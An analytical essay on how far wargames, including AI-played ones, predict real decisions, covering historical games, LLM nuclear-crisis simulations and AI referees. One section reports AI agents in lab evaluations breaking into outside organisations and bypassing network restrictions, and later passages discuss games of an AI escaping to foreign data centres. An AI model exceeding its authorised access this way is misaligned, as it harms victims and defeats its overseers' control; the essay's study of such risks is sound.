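P(failure | warning) = P(F) × P(W | F) / [P(F) × P(W | F) + P(S) × P(W | S)]

Suppose a policy has a 30% chance of failing, and wargames warn of 90% of failures. A warning raises the probability of failure to 66% if the games also warn before 20% of successes, but only to 33% if they warn before 80% of successes. The Sigma games provide evidence about how often games warn of failures, but none about how often they warn before successes.

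Nobody has the records to fill in the missing number. Most games stay classified or go unreported, and historians look for the ones that came before disasters. Schneider mentions another of these, Desert Crossing, a 1990s game that predicted that rebuilding Iraq after an invasion would be long and difficult. People don't write articles about games that predicted quagmires that never came. Even Sigma's record is incomplete, because researchers can't find the file on the 1963 game.

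The US Naval War College's games before the Pacific war have the same problem. They missed more than the kamikaze attacks, which Admiral Nimitz said were the only surprise. In August 1942, Japanese ships sank four Allied cruisers in one night off Savo Island. American officers had underrated the Japanese navy's skill at night fighting. They also didn't know how far its torpedoes could travel, and the college's rules couldn't include the weapon because American intelligence hadn't discovered it.

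Nimitz did admit that the games missed the kamikaze attacks, a choice by Japanese commanders that American officers playing Japan hadn't thought of. The games were probably most useful on questions of distance, fuel and repair, which don't depend on how well an American can imitate a Japanese admiral. They helped persuade the navy that its fleet couldn't simply rush across the Pacific to relieve the Philippines and would have to take islands for bases on the way.

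### Does it matter who plays?

Green's role-players were mostly students with no experience of the jobs they were playing and nothing at stake, while the real nurses, managers and football players had their pay or their companies to think about. The role-players still matched them 62% of the time. So, at least in ordinary disputes, a group without experience or real stakes can behave much like the people it represents.

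Casting people to suit their roles made little difference in Green's two small comparisons. In eight of the groups that role-played the steel company's dispute, he gave the chairman's role to "natural leaders" and the financial roles to students who were good with numbers. Five of those eight groups chose the real decision, as did five of the other nine. For the nurses' dispute, he also recruited two groups of actual negotiators, managers and mediators, which is too few to prove anything. Neither group reached an agreement in an hour and a half, though both picked the real outcome when asked how the talks would have ended.

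Experience didn't help people who only made predictions. Game theorists with fewer than five years in the field were right 38% of the time, compared with 29% for those with more. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2021), reports that conflict experts did no better than chance when they relied on their own judgement.

Being given a role can change how people judge, which may explain why students do so well. Green cites an experiment in which people read identical papers about a legal dispute and estimated a fair settlement. Some were told they would represent the complainant and others the defendant, and each group's estimates leaned towards its own side. Similarly, a student playing a union official can want higher pay for nurses without having done the job.

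The political scientist Joshua Kertzer found something similar in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), which pooled 162 experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and ordinary people. He concluded that scholars tend to exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. However, these experiments tested individuals, so they may not show how a cabinet makes decisions as a group in a crisis.

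Averch and Lavin noted that their RAND players had neither the background information of real officials nor the emotions of a real crisis. The players also faced nobody outside the room who resisted, delayed or quietly undermined their decisions, as officials sometimes do even with a president's orders. Choosing more experienced players can reduce the gap in background information, but not the other two differences.

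Senior players can also cause problems. Brewer noted in *Gaming* (1974), a RAND survey, that busy officials may be as interested in sizing up their colleagues and rivals as in the subject of the game. A minister watched by people she works with every day might be more cautious than a student, or more eager to look tough.

For AI games, the type of decision probably matters more than the players' rank. Students could plausibly play two companies bargaining over a shared safety rule, because each side's interests are easy to grasp. They would be less useful as engineers deciding whether a strange result in a safety test comes from a fault in the test or a danger in the model. No player, however senior, faces the same stakes as a chief executive when a delay might cost the company tens of billions of dollars.

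### Evidence or only ideas?

Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones argued about what games can establish in drafts they circulated inside RAND in 1964. Levine republished the exchange 27 years later because he still found it relevant, according to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), a blog post on its history.

Levine thought that games offered "ersatz history" and "ersatz people". In his view, the scenarios were too far from current events, and the players too unlike the officials they represented, for a game to produce even useful hypotheses. He also worried that players would come to see a possible future as probable after playing through it, and that readers would mistake a game's result for a policy conclusion if it was worded like one.

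Schelling, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, replied that a person thinking alone can't reproduce some of what happens between two sides, such as one misreading the other's threat or failing to notice a concession. For that, a game needs at least two groups that decide separately and can't see each other's plans. He compared this to a drawing with a face hidden in it. The artist already knows where the face is, so he has to show the drawing to someone else to learn how hard it is to find.

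Jones, who had designed RAND's three European crisis games, defended the scenarios. He pointed out that many quarrels last for years, so a designer can build a plausible near-future scenario by adding future weapons to current disputes. He claimed only that this was better than preparing to fight the last war again, not that it was a perfect guide to what forces the country would need.

Green's later results support Schelling, because people who interacted predicted decisions far better than people who only thought about them. The results also weaken the complaint about ersatz people, but they don't address the complaint about ersatz history, because every dispute Green used had actually happened.

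Schelling's argument also implies that games can establish limited claims as well as generate ideas. If Blue sends a signal that it considers obvious and Red misses it, the game has proved that an intelligent person can miss it. One game is enough for that, and it doesn't matter much whether Red is a general or a student. But estimating how often real governments would miss the signal requires many games and players who resemble real officials.

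Other writers have mostly taken positions between Levine's and Schelling's. Averch and Lavin, writing in the same year, held that their crisis games predicted poorly but were useful for generating theories to test by other means. Rubel argued in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006) that games can produce real knowledge, but that this knowledge depends on the game's assumptions and indicates what could happen, not what will. In *Why Wargaming Works* (2011), Peter Perla and Ed McGrady emphasized the players, who live through a story and are changed by it.

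Sigma fits Perla and McGrady's account well. George Ball, a senior State Department official, and John McCone, the CIA director, both recorded that the games reduced their confidence in bombing. But a vivid experience can change people's minds whether or not it is accurate. If Control had decided that Hanoi would give in after a month, the same players might have left as convinced supporters of the air campaign.

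Wargamers rarely define a good game as one that matches reality. Downes-Martin and colleagues used a definition of validity that requires suitable objectives, play that follows the design, honest reporting, and a sponsor who accepts the game as valid. They call these conditions necessary but insufficient. A game could meet all four and still be wrong about what any real leader would do. Game theory is a younger field than wargaming, which is two centuries old, but Armstrong thought it strange that game theorists had worked for half a century with so little evidence on whether their predictions came true, and compared them to medical researchers who never test their drugs.

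### The breaches of 2026

Real events in the summer of 2026 partly tested the AI games. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August incident report. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three other organisations during badly configured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported.

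Both companies then paused some of their work. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models and a longer delay to its largest planned training run. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After another agent bypassed network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI announced a much broader pause for its most capable models. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

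Later, on 25 September, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, Axios reported. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force.

Few claims from the games can be compared with these events, because most of what RAND recorded is advice, such as that the government needs better ways to trace attacks, rather than prediction. Three claims published by 2025 come closest to predicting how companies or governments would behave.

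| Claim from the games | Published | What happened in 2026 | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team ready to deploy transformative AI delays over safety (Intelligence Rising) | 2024 | OpenAI shelved a release over safety, but it had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra two days after rating it a critical cyber risk | Mixed, and neither model is transformative AI in the game's sense |
| Governments react too late (Intelligence Rising) | 2024 | The accord came about eleven weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure | Good, but almost any response could count as late |
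| If a rogue AI is behind an attack, officials want to work with China immediately (Robot Insurgency) | 2025 | The two countries agreed on a channel after about ten weeks | Right direction, wrong speed |

The last row needs the most caution. In RAND's scenario, people had died and the AI agents were still spreading, whereas the agents in July 2026 broke into computer systems and OpenAI contained them. The channel also followed a summit between Trump and Xi, who might have agreed to create it even without the breach.

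The comparison in the first row depends on which real decision a reader picks. OpenAI's pauses suggest that the game made companies look more reckless than they are. But Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google still announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. OpenAI's delay also fits the suspicion that the game's fixed ending, as well as the players' attitudes, led them to deploy every time.

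Some newer reports don't belong in the table. The games behind RAND's report on five scenarios ended in February 2026, so hindsight can't have affected what the players said. RAND's economic report covers games up to May, so RAND finished it either shortly before the breaches or after them. Authors still writing in August can choose, with hindsight, which of many recorded worries to put first. One of the five scenarios is called "Cyber Surprise", but the title's resemblance to later events isn't evidence that the players behaved as OpenAI or the White House did.

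A fair test also needs a baseline. Green, for example, compared role-players with chance and with unaided judgement. The obvious baseline here is to assume that governments will do what they did last time. In July 2023, the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies, and in May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss the risks of AI. A prediction of another voluntary agreement and more talks with China would have been at least as accurate as the games.

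Another claim from Intelligence Rising, that parties to an agreement usually cheat, is still unresolved. Since September, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Six companies have signed the accord, and the US and China expect to hold their next exchange by November. These promises are weaker than the agreements in the game, so breaking them might be less tempting. But the claim was made before the promises, and nobody yet knows who will keep them. If researchers write down now what would count as cheating, they will have a cleaner test than any of the three in the table.

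## Can language models stand in for human players?

Language models could remove the main obstacle to running wargames as experiments, which is how long games with human players take. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, models can play hundreds of games in hours, while people need months to play dozens. A model can also write down its reasoning every turn, so less of the game's data is lost when it ends.

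Language models can do three jobs in a wargame. A model that plays an American president in place of a person should make the choices people would make in that role, which researchers can check by having people play it too. A model that plays the adversary against human opponents has to behave like a particular government, which experts on that government can judge. A model that referees has to rule correctly, and at the very least give the same ruling when a move is repeated.

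Testing a model doesn't always require comparing it with people. A government that plans to use a model's advice in a crisis needs to know what the model recommends under pressure, whether or not a person would recommend the same thing. The War on the Rocks essay argues that such tests should count as wargames, though NATO's handbook reserves the term for games in which people make the decisions.

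### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Research on models as players grew quickly in 2024. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simple conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Payne objected that models in such studies mostly made a single decision, which is weak evidence of how they handle threats and reputation over many turns.

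He had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action. The action didn't have to match the announcement, and neither side saw the other's choice before making its own.

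The menu had 30 actions: eight concessions; a return to the pre-crisis positions; 11 diplomatic, economic and conventional military measures; and ten nuclear ones. Payne gave each action a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but showed the models only the descriptions. Nuclear actions carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that pushed them one to three steps higher, and the opponent couldn't tell it was an accident.

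A running balance of territory decided the winner. The side that chose the higher-numbered action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two numbers, and a side that got five points ahead won immediately. A game could also end if one side surrendered or both chose all-out war at the same time. Nine games had no deadline, only a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

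In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side reached the level Payne calls tactical nuclear use. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (one game, by choice) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (two games, both by accident) |

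Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened because the accident rule escalated the move it had chosen, which was a last nuclear warning in one war and a series of tactical strikes in the other. Some of Payne's footnotes nonetheless describe these wars as the model's choice. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

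The 95% is probably somewhat too high, because Payne's scale places two threats against cities above actual strikes on military targets. A model that only made such a threat counts as having reached the level of use. Payne mentions three strategic threats that came before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If no strike followed in those games, the share falls to 17 of 21, or 81%, and some of those 17 may have been accidents. Even so, people used nuclear weapons in only two of the 26 crisis games at MIT.

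### What the rules rewarded

Payne's rules differed from those of the MIT games and favoured escalation. A concession always lost territory to any tougher move, which may fully explain why no model made one. A human player who wanted to win would have had little reason to concede either. Payne calls the lack of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have made models able to escalate but not to give in, which is also possible.

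The scoring also gave a state a reason to use nuclear weapons early. Until someone had used one, the two strongest threats counted no more than a much weaker one. And because the software checked for a winner right after each pair of moves, a strike large enough to win left the victim no turn to retaliate, and fear of retaliation is the usual reason not to launch such a strike. The models didn't see the numbers, but they saw how the balance had changed after every earlier turn, so they could learn that tough moves shifted it in their favor. Human players also used nuclear weapons under a similar reward, in the mathematicians' version of RAND's Cold War Game.

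All three all-out wars occurred in the two scenarios that threatened the players' survival. In one, each side read that its opponent was about to launch and that "success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations". In the other, the players read that all options must be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. Models that attacked after reading these briefings may have been following them.

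Payne's most interesting result is how much a deadline changed GPT-5.2's behavior. It reached tactical nuclear use in only 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Against the other models, it won none of its four open-ended games and six of its eight games with deadlines. A safety test without a deadline would have made it look harmless. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, since the scenarios about survival all had deadlines. But GPT-5.2 also went nuclear in both of its games about mining rights, where survival wasn't at stake, so the deadline itself probably mattered. The mining scenario also stated a winner-takes-all rule, so a clear objective could have had the same effect.

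Payne describes the models as having distinct strategic personalities, with Gemini as a "madman" who used unpredictability as a tool. Some of this came from the briefing, which described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and his style as "intuitive with bravado". Gemini repeated that phrase in its reasoning. However, the models responded differently to the same briefings. Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, Claude in 14% and GPT-5.2 in none.

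Payne collected about 780,000 words of the models' reasoning. He made the models write this reasoning before choosing a move, so it wasn't a justification invented afterwards, but it still may not have caused their moves. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 repeatedly described its position as deteriorating and then did little about it.

### A way out, until Red had an objective

The War on the Rocks essay, also from 2026, describes a game that went very differently. Two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, faced a military crisis over an old border dispute, and AI players set their own goals and described their own moves. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The writers had expected escalation after reading Rivera and Payne, and they then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, the writers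 gave Red an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

The writers played each version only a few times. Suppose they played each one three times, and all three games with the objective went nuclear while none of the other six did. There are 84 ways to pick three games out of nine, so if the objective made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 84 chance that the three nuclear games were the three with the objective. On those assumptions, chance is an unlikely explanation. The early games also show that AI players don't always escalate.

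But the experiment can't show why its early games were so much calmer than Payne's, because it changed at least two things. It left the goals open and let players invent their moves instead of picking from a menu. According to the paper, it isn't known which change mattered.

Their hypothesis is that a game's objectives cause escalation, not the models' disposition. In an earlier essay for the same magazine, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had attributed escalation to the text models learn from, which they argued is "heavily skewed toward coercive strategies" and contains much less reasoning about how to de-escalate. Both explanations could be right if models act cautiously when they have no particular goal but draw on the Cold War literature about winning when ordered to win.

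Researchers could partly settle this by having models play four versions of the game, with or without an objective and with or without a menu. A hundred runs of each would take little compute. Researchers would also need some human teams to play with the same objective. If people ordered to settle the dispute on their terms use nuclear weapons as often as the models do, the models' training text isn't needed to explain the result.

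The best use of AI players for now is probably to find which parts of a game to test on people. For example, if a designer finds that one sentence in the briefing turns a peaceful game into a nuclear war, they can test that sentence with human players.

### Models and students with the same choices

Neither of these experiments included human players. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students at American universities in four simulations. Three were about international tensions in the Middle East, around Taiwan and in the Arctic, and the fourth was about a wildfire in the United States. Each group played one country or organisation, and in each round it picked one economic, one security and one political action from lists of three to six options. The models received the same background material and lists.

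| Model | Same choice as the students, round 1 (63 decisions) | Round 2 (45 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Someone picking at random from three to six options would agree with the students between 17% and 33% of the time. The four best models therefore did clearly better than chance in the first round, but no model did in the second.

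Solopova and colleagues conclude that models approximate human decisions at first and then diverge as a crisis develops. The study's design suggests two simpler reasons for the drop in agreement. First, the students saw and discussed the results of the first round before making their second set of choices. The prompt printed in the paper asks the model for both rounds in a single answer, so the model had to plan its second move without knowing what the first had led to. Second, the wildfire simulation, which had the highest agreement of the four, lasted only one round, so it raised the averages for the first round but not the second.

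The same prompt asks one model to decide for every country at once. Schelling thought games were for surprising players with each other's moves, which can't happen when one model writes all the moves. A fairer comparison would use a separate copy of the model for each country and show each copy the results between rounds.

The 54% agreement rate is also hard to interpret, because only one group of students played each role. A second group might have agreed with the first no more often than Gemini did, so we don't know what score a perfect stand-in would get. The students were themselves standing in for officials. Green's experiments give some reason to trust students in that role for ordinary disputes, but much less for a crisis over Taiwan.

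About a third of the models' explanations in these simulations relied mainly on stability and de-escalation, and few used openly adversarial arguments. GPT-5.2 was one of the most cooperative in tone, but it used nuclear weapons in all of Payne's games with a deadline, so either study alone would give a badly misleading picture of it.

### A precise estimate of the wrong number

Suppose that in a certain crisis people escalate 20% of the time and a model escalates 60% of the time. A researcher who doesn't know either figure has the model play the crisis n times. On average, the squared error of her estimate of what people do is

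squared error = (0.60 − 0.20)² + (0.60 × 0.40) / n

The first term is the model's bias, the gap between what it does and what people do. The second is error due to chance, and only it shrinks as the number of games grows. The table shows the square root of the total, a measure of the typical error.

| Games played by the model | 95% interval for the escalation rate | Typical error as an estimate of human behaviour |
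|---|---|---|
| 25 | 41% to 79% | 41.2 points |
| 100 | 50% to 70% | 40.3 points |
| 1,000 | 57% to 63% | 40.0 points |
| 10,000 | 59% to 61% | 40.0 points |

After a thousand games, the researcher has a narrow interval around 60%, but the true figure for people is far from it. The War on the Rocks essay compares this to a butcher weighing the same steak a hundred times with his thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise weight that is still too high.

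If the players resemble the people they represent, the error in human games comes only from chance. The typical error of n such games is the square root of 0.20 × 0.80 / n. A single game has a typical error of 40 percentage points, the same as an unlimited number of games played by the model. Two human games would have a smaller typical error than a million played by the model, and 20 human games would have a typical error of nine points.

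Researchers could measure a model's bias and subtract it, but small biases take many human games to detect. If the model is known to escalate in 60% of games and people escalate in 20%, a dozen human games have about an 80% chance of revealing the difference. If people escalate in 50%, the same chance of detection requires about 190 human games, and a researcher who has that many has little need for the model.

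A correction also has to hold in new scenarios. GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear use went from 17% to 100% between Payne's two types of game, and it would be surprising if people's rate changed by exactly the same amount. For the same reason, researchers can't assume that a biased model gets differences right. Suppose people go from 20% to 30% when they receive certain advice. If the model goes from 60% to 70%, it estimates the advice's effect correctly. If it goes from 60% to 95%, it overstates the effect by 25 points, and more runs would make the estimate more precise without removing that error.

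Using several models helps only with the biases they don't share. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts with three older models and counted how often each attacked civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 did so 3.47 times per simulation and Gemini-2.5 0.90 times, so choosing one over the other would have changed a study's reported rate nearly fourfold. There is no reason to expect human commanders to match the average of the two. If all models have learned from the same unbalanced literature on nuclear strategy, as Panda and Reddie suspect, they could all be wrong in the same direction.

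A correction measured on one model may not fit its successor, so new models may need new measurements. Payne expected newer versions to supersede his three models soon, possibly with different behaviour. He noticed that the three models' styles resembled those that earlier models from the same companies had shown in a study of repeated prisoner's dilemma games. Some of a model's bias may therefore carry over, but the resemblance is too loose to base a correction on.

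### ChatGPT as Russia

A model playing the adversary doesn't have to reproduce the average behaviour of human players. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports on a November 2025 game in which the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT play Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. In the prompt, the organisers specified how much weight the model should give to different Russian institutions and penalised moves that risked NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval or unrest at home. A gamemaster checked the model's moves for obvious errors but didn't rewrite them.

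The attachés and four outside experts on Russia judged the model's play coherent and in many ways recognisably Russian. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model blocked the way with armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged video footage to make the boarding look like aggression. This split the NATO players between those who wanted to keep pushing and those who feared losing the public argument. The split was a success for an exercise meant to find out where an alliance might divide.

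The experts mainly complained that the model was too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat or did anything disproportionate or emotional, and one expert remarked that people don't always think of the Kremlin as "logical and measured". This is almost the opposite of what Payne found, and the instructions are again a likely cause. Wolfe points out that the penalty for escalation encouraged caution, and that the prompt described Russia's institutions but not Vladimir Putin's temperament.

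Two other faults matter more for anyone who wants to learn from the game. Some participants thought the model kept up the pressure whatever NATO did, so playing against it would have been a poor test of whether a NATO response could change Russia's behaviour. The model also made factual errors. It offered Poland better terms on Russian liquefied gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland, and it cited a 1974 treaty as the basis for a "safety zone" around the platform, though the treaty provides for no such zones. The Latvian attaché caught the second error during play, but less expert players might have based their response on it.

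The evaluation rests on one game and on people's impressions of it. No human team played Russia for comparison, and human teams have blind spots too, as the unforeseen kamikaze attacks showed. A better test would give experts written records of several games, some with people playing Russia and some with a model, without saying which was which. Their expectations of AI would then not influence their ratings of plausibility. Even this test would show only that the model's play matches the experts' picture of Russia, which may be wrong.

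### How much depends on an AI referee?

Consistency is the easiest thing to check in a referee, especially when the referee is a model, because a model can rule on the same move again without remembering its first ruling. In a preprint, Epstein found that AI referees reversed far more outcomes on a second run when they set the odds themselves than when they adjusted odds from a rulebook. Under either method, replacing Anthropic's Opus 5 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro changed outcomes only about three percentage points more often than the referees' own inconsistency would explain, and even that difference is uncertain because it comes from only nine games.

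Whether an inconsistent referee spoils a study depends on how many rulings each conclusion rests on. Epstein's test game was about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and its aftermath. In all nine games under the rulebook, the players adopted a condition on the release of future AI agents. This finding depended on 190 rulings. It held under every change of referee, and when referees were run a second time, only one run altered it, in a single game. In six games under the rulebook, but in all nine under a panel of four AI referees, the next generation of agents resumed the work of the agents behind the break-in. This finding depended on only 15 rulings, and running the same referee a second time changed the number of games in which it occurred. Anyone who publishes a conclusion from a game can count the rulings behind it.

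Panels didn't provide the warning signs a designer might hope for. Epstein expected the four referees to disagree most about the rulings where the panel was most likely to overturn the rulebook, but how widely they disagreed had almost no relation to whether it did. The referees could also answer "not sure", but none of them did in 1,511 rulings.

Another risk of an all-AI game is that a model may judge its own moves. Epstein cited research showing that models tend to prefer their own text, and used scripted moves to avoid this problem.

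None of this establishes whether the rulings were right. The average chance of success was 59% in the scripted players' estimates of their own actions, 67% to 77% in the AI referees' rulings, depending on the model and the method, and 74% under the rulebook. Every referee's odds were therefore higher than the players', and neither a second run nor a different company's model would have shown whether they were too high. Epstein had no human rulings on the same moves for comparison, and plans to have people judge 40 of those moves blind.

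## What can be concluded when the outcome cannot be checked?

Even if human judges agree with Epstein's AI referees on all 40 moves, nobody will know whether they are right, because the events in his game never happened. The same problem affects nearly every study of a future decision about AI. How much it matters depends on the study's claims.

| Claim | What it takes to support it | Is it possible without a real outcome? |
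|---|---|---|
| A path is possible | One coherent example, with every step checked | Yes |
| A plan has a flaw | One failure that comes from the plan and not from an umpire's ruling | Yes |
| One factor changes decisions | Many games that differ only in that factor | Yes for the players; for real leaders, only as far as the players resemble them |
| An outcome has a given probability | A record of similar cases with known outcomes | No |

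### From possible paths to probabilities

Ellison and Shepherd, in *Might Wargaming be Another Instance Where "Anything You Can Do, AI Can Do Better"?*, describe wargames as immersive thought experiments. But the players make real decisions, so a single game can prove that an informed person might, for example, hide an accident from an ally. If an AI system in a game copies itself to a foreign data centre, however, this shows only that the umpire allowed it, and someone has to check separately whether it is technically possible. Because so many things are possible, showing that something could happen matters mainly when someone's plan assumed it couldn't.

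Games have historically been good at finding flaws in plans, according to John Hanley, a former naval strategist whose paper appears in the report by Downes-Martin and colleagues. In February 1990, about six months before Iraq invaded Kuwait, a US Navy study group played out an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. The group found that the navy had too few precision weapons and would have difficulty transporting forces to the region. Hanley counts this as a successful prediction, but the weapons shortage did not depend on whether Iraq invaded, and officers could confirm it by counting the weapons.

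Writing a scenario takes less effort and can also reveal flaws. The AI Futures Project argues in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) that many proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. Suppose a company plans to halt all training and testing of a model after an incident and resume once tests show that the model is safe. Writing out what happens next would reveal that the company can't resume, because the plan also halts the tests it needs. Even if ten such stories reveal no flaws in a plan, it could still have one.

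Researchers can also test a claim that one factor changes decisions, because they can observe what the players decide. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* tested such a claim in a series of wargames that varied how much the players knew. The players had at least ten years of national security experience. Good experiments are rare, though. League and Dawson (2026) write in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that most of the self-described analytic games they reviewed had too few control runs or didn't properly assess statistical significance.

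Wargames cannot establish how likely an outcome is. Hanley says that one play of a wargame can no more predict a specific outcome than one baseball game can predict the score and injuries in the next. Brewer wrote in 1974 that a game could reveal a range of feasible outcomes but generally could not identify the most likely one.

Large computer models don't solve the problem. Hanley gives a rule for estimating their error, which is to multiply the error of a typical variable by the square root of the number of variables. For a combat model with 5,000 variables, each about 10% off,

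0.10 × √5,000 ≈ 7

The result is then accurate only to within a factor of about seven, so a forecast of 1,000 casualties could mean anything from about 140 to 7,000. An analyst can still give a probability after a game or simulation, but it will be her own judgement rather than a measurement.

### What is different about advanced AI

Military planners often lack real outcomes too. League and Dawson point out that nobody has fought a nuclear war, so players' behaviour at the top of the escalation ladder cannot be compared with real events. They suggest comparing AI players with human ones, with the best strategies that game theory can calculate, and with historical crises. The comparison with historical crises is weaker because a language model may repeat what it has read about them. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the situation in the game.

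Even these comparisons are harder to make for advanced AI, because nobody knows what a system that doesn't exist yet will be able to do, whereas nuclear strategists know what their weapons do. Past crises are still a guide to how people behave, such as how long ministers take to agree on whom to blame. Hanley takes a similar view of the wargames played before the Second World War. He thinks they spared officers many surprises in the campaigns that followed but couldn't have anticipated atomic weapons.

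The hardest role to fill in a wargame is an AI more capable than any human, because people can't play above their own ability, just as a weak chess player can't play like a grandmaster on request. Designers can give the AI's player extra time, several helpers or secret information. Alternatively, an umpire can rule that the AI's plan works without anyone explaining how. Such a ruling makes the AI's ability an assumption of the game, so the game can't provide evidence about that ability.

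Some wargame results are informative even when the outcome cannot be checked. If a company's security team loses to a human playing the AI, and the umpire wasn't generous to that player, a more capable system with the same goals should be able to do at least as well. A win for the security team is only weak evidence that the company is safe, because a better player might have found a move that the human missed.

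Schelling's best argument for games is that no one, however clever, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him", but an opponent may think of them. The quotation is from a 1987 essay, excerpted in *Thomas Schelling* (2020), a post on the blog Conversable Economist. Schelling also credited games with motivating people and letting them try out policies that they wouldn't yet want to propose in earnest. He thought that ordinary analysis could in principle produce all the other insights that games do.

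The argument also implies that a game can produce only what occurs to at least one of its designers, umpires or players. American officers wargamed a war with Japan for years without thinking of kamikaze attacks. In a game about advanced AI, the AI is the party most likely to do something nobody has thought of, but it isn't one of the players.

### Warnings that prevent their own test

Brewer noted that policies can change the course of events that a projection describes. A warning is usually a claim about what will happen if nobody acts. If somebody does act, the warning becomes a counterfactual and can be judged only by the rules for counterfactuals. For example, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up the chance to learn what the planned release would have led to.

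A warning that prevents a disaster can look like a false alarm, which distorts the track record of warnings. Suppose that researchers issue 100 warnings and 60 are correct. Officials heed 50 of them, including 40 of the correct ones, and prevent those 40 disasters. They ignore the other 50, and 20 disasters follow. Someone who counts 20 disasters after 100 warnings will conclude that 20% of the warnings were correct. Counting only the ignored warnings gives 40%, which is still too low because the officials were good at picking out the correct ones. A researcher whose warnings are always heeded can make the opposite mistake and claim that every one of them prevented a disaster.

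Part of a warning may still be testable after someone has acted on it. If researchers warn that a model will break out of its authorised limits and attack other companies, they can test in a sealed environment whether it breaks out of those limits, even if its developer never releases it.

### What one game is worth

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a dispute over a stolen AI model would escalate to military force. She then watches a game about such a dispute, and it escalates. Suppose also that games of this sort escalate with probability 0.7 if the real crisis would escalate, and 0.5 if it wouldn't. By Bayes' rule,

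P(real escalation | game escalates) = (0.20 × 0.7) / [(0.20 × 0.7) + (0.80 × 0.5)] = 0.14 / 0.54 ≈ 0.26

The official should raise her estimate from 20% to 26%. If the game had stayed peaceful, she should have lowered it to 13%. Either way, the game changes her estimate by only six or seven percentage points, because it would have been fairly likely to escalate even if the real crisis wouldn't.

The table shows how the result changes with different assumptions about the games.

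| Game escalates if the real crisis would | Game escalates if it wouldn't | Estimate after one escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 26% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 64% |

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching every real escalation. League and Dawson think that games give players a strong bias towards action that real crises lack, which would make false alarms common. But a designer of early crisis games told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that he had expected to bring players easily to the brink of nuclear war. The first game he took part in was meant to study what would happen at the headquarters of the American nuclear bomber force, but over many games hardly anything happened there. An escalation in one of his games would have been stronger evidence than an escalation in a game that pushes its players to act. Nobody knows the right numbers for the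 table, because measuring them would take many real crises and a game about each one.

### Ten games by one team

Suppose the official watches ten games and all ten escalate. If each were independent evidence, she would multiply her odds by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, ten times. Her odds would rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 7.2, a probability of 88%.

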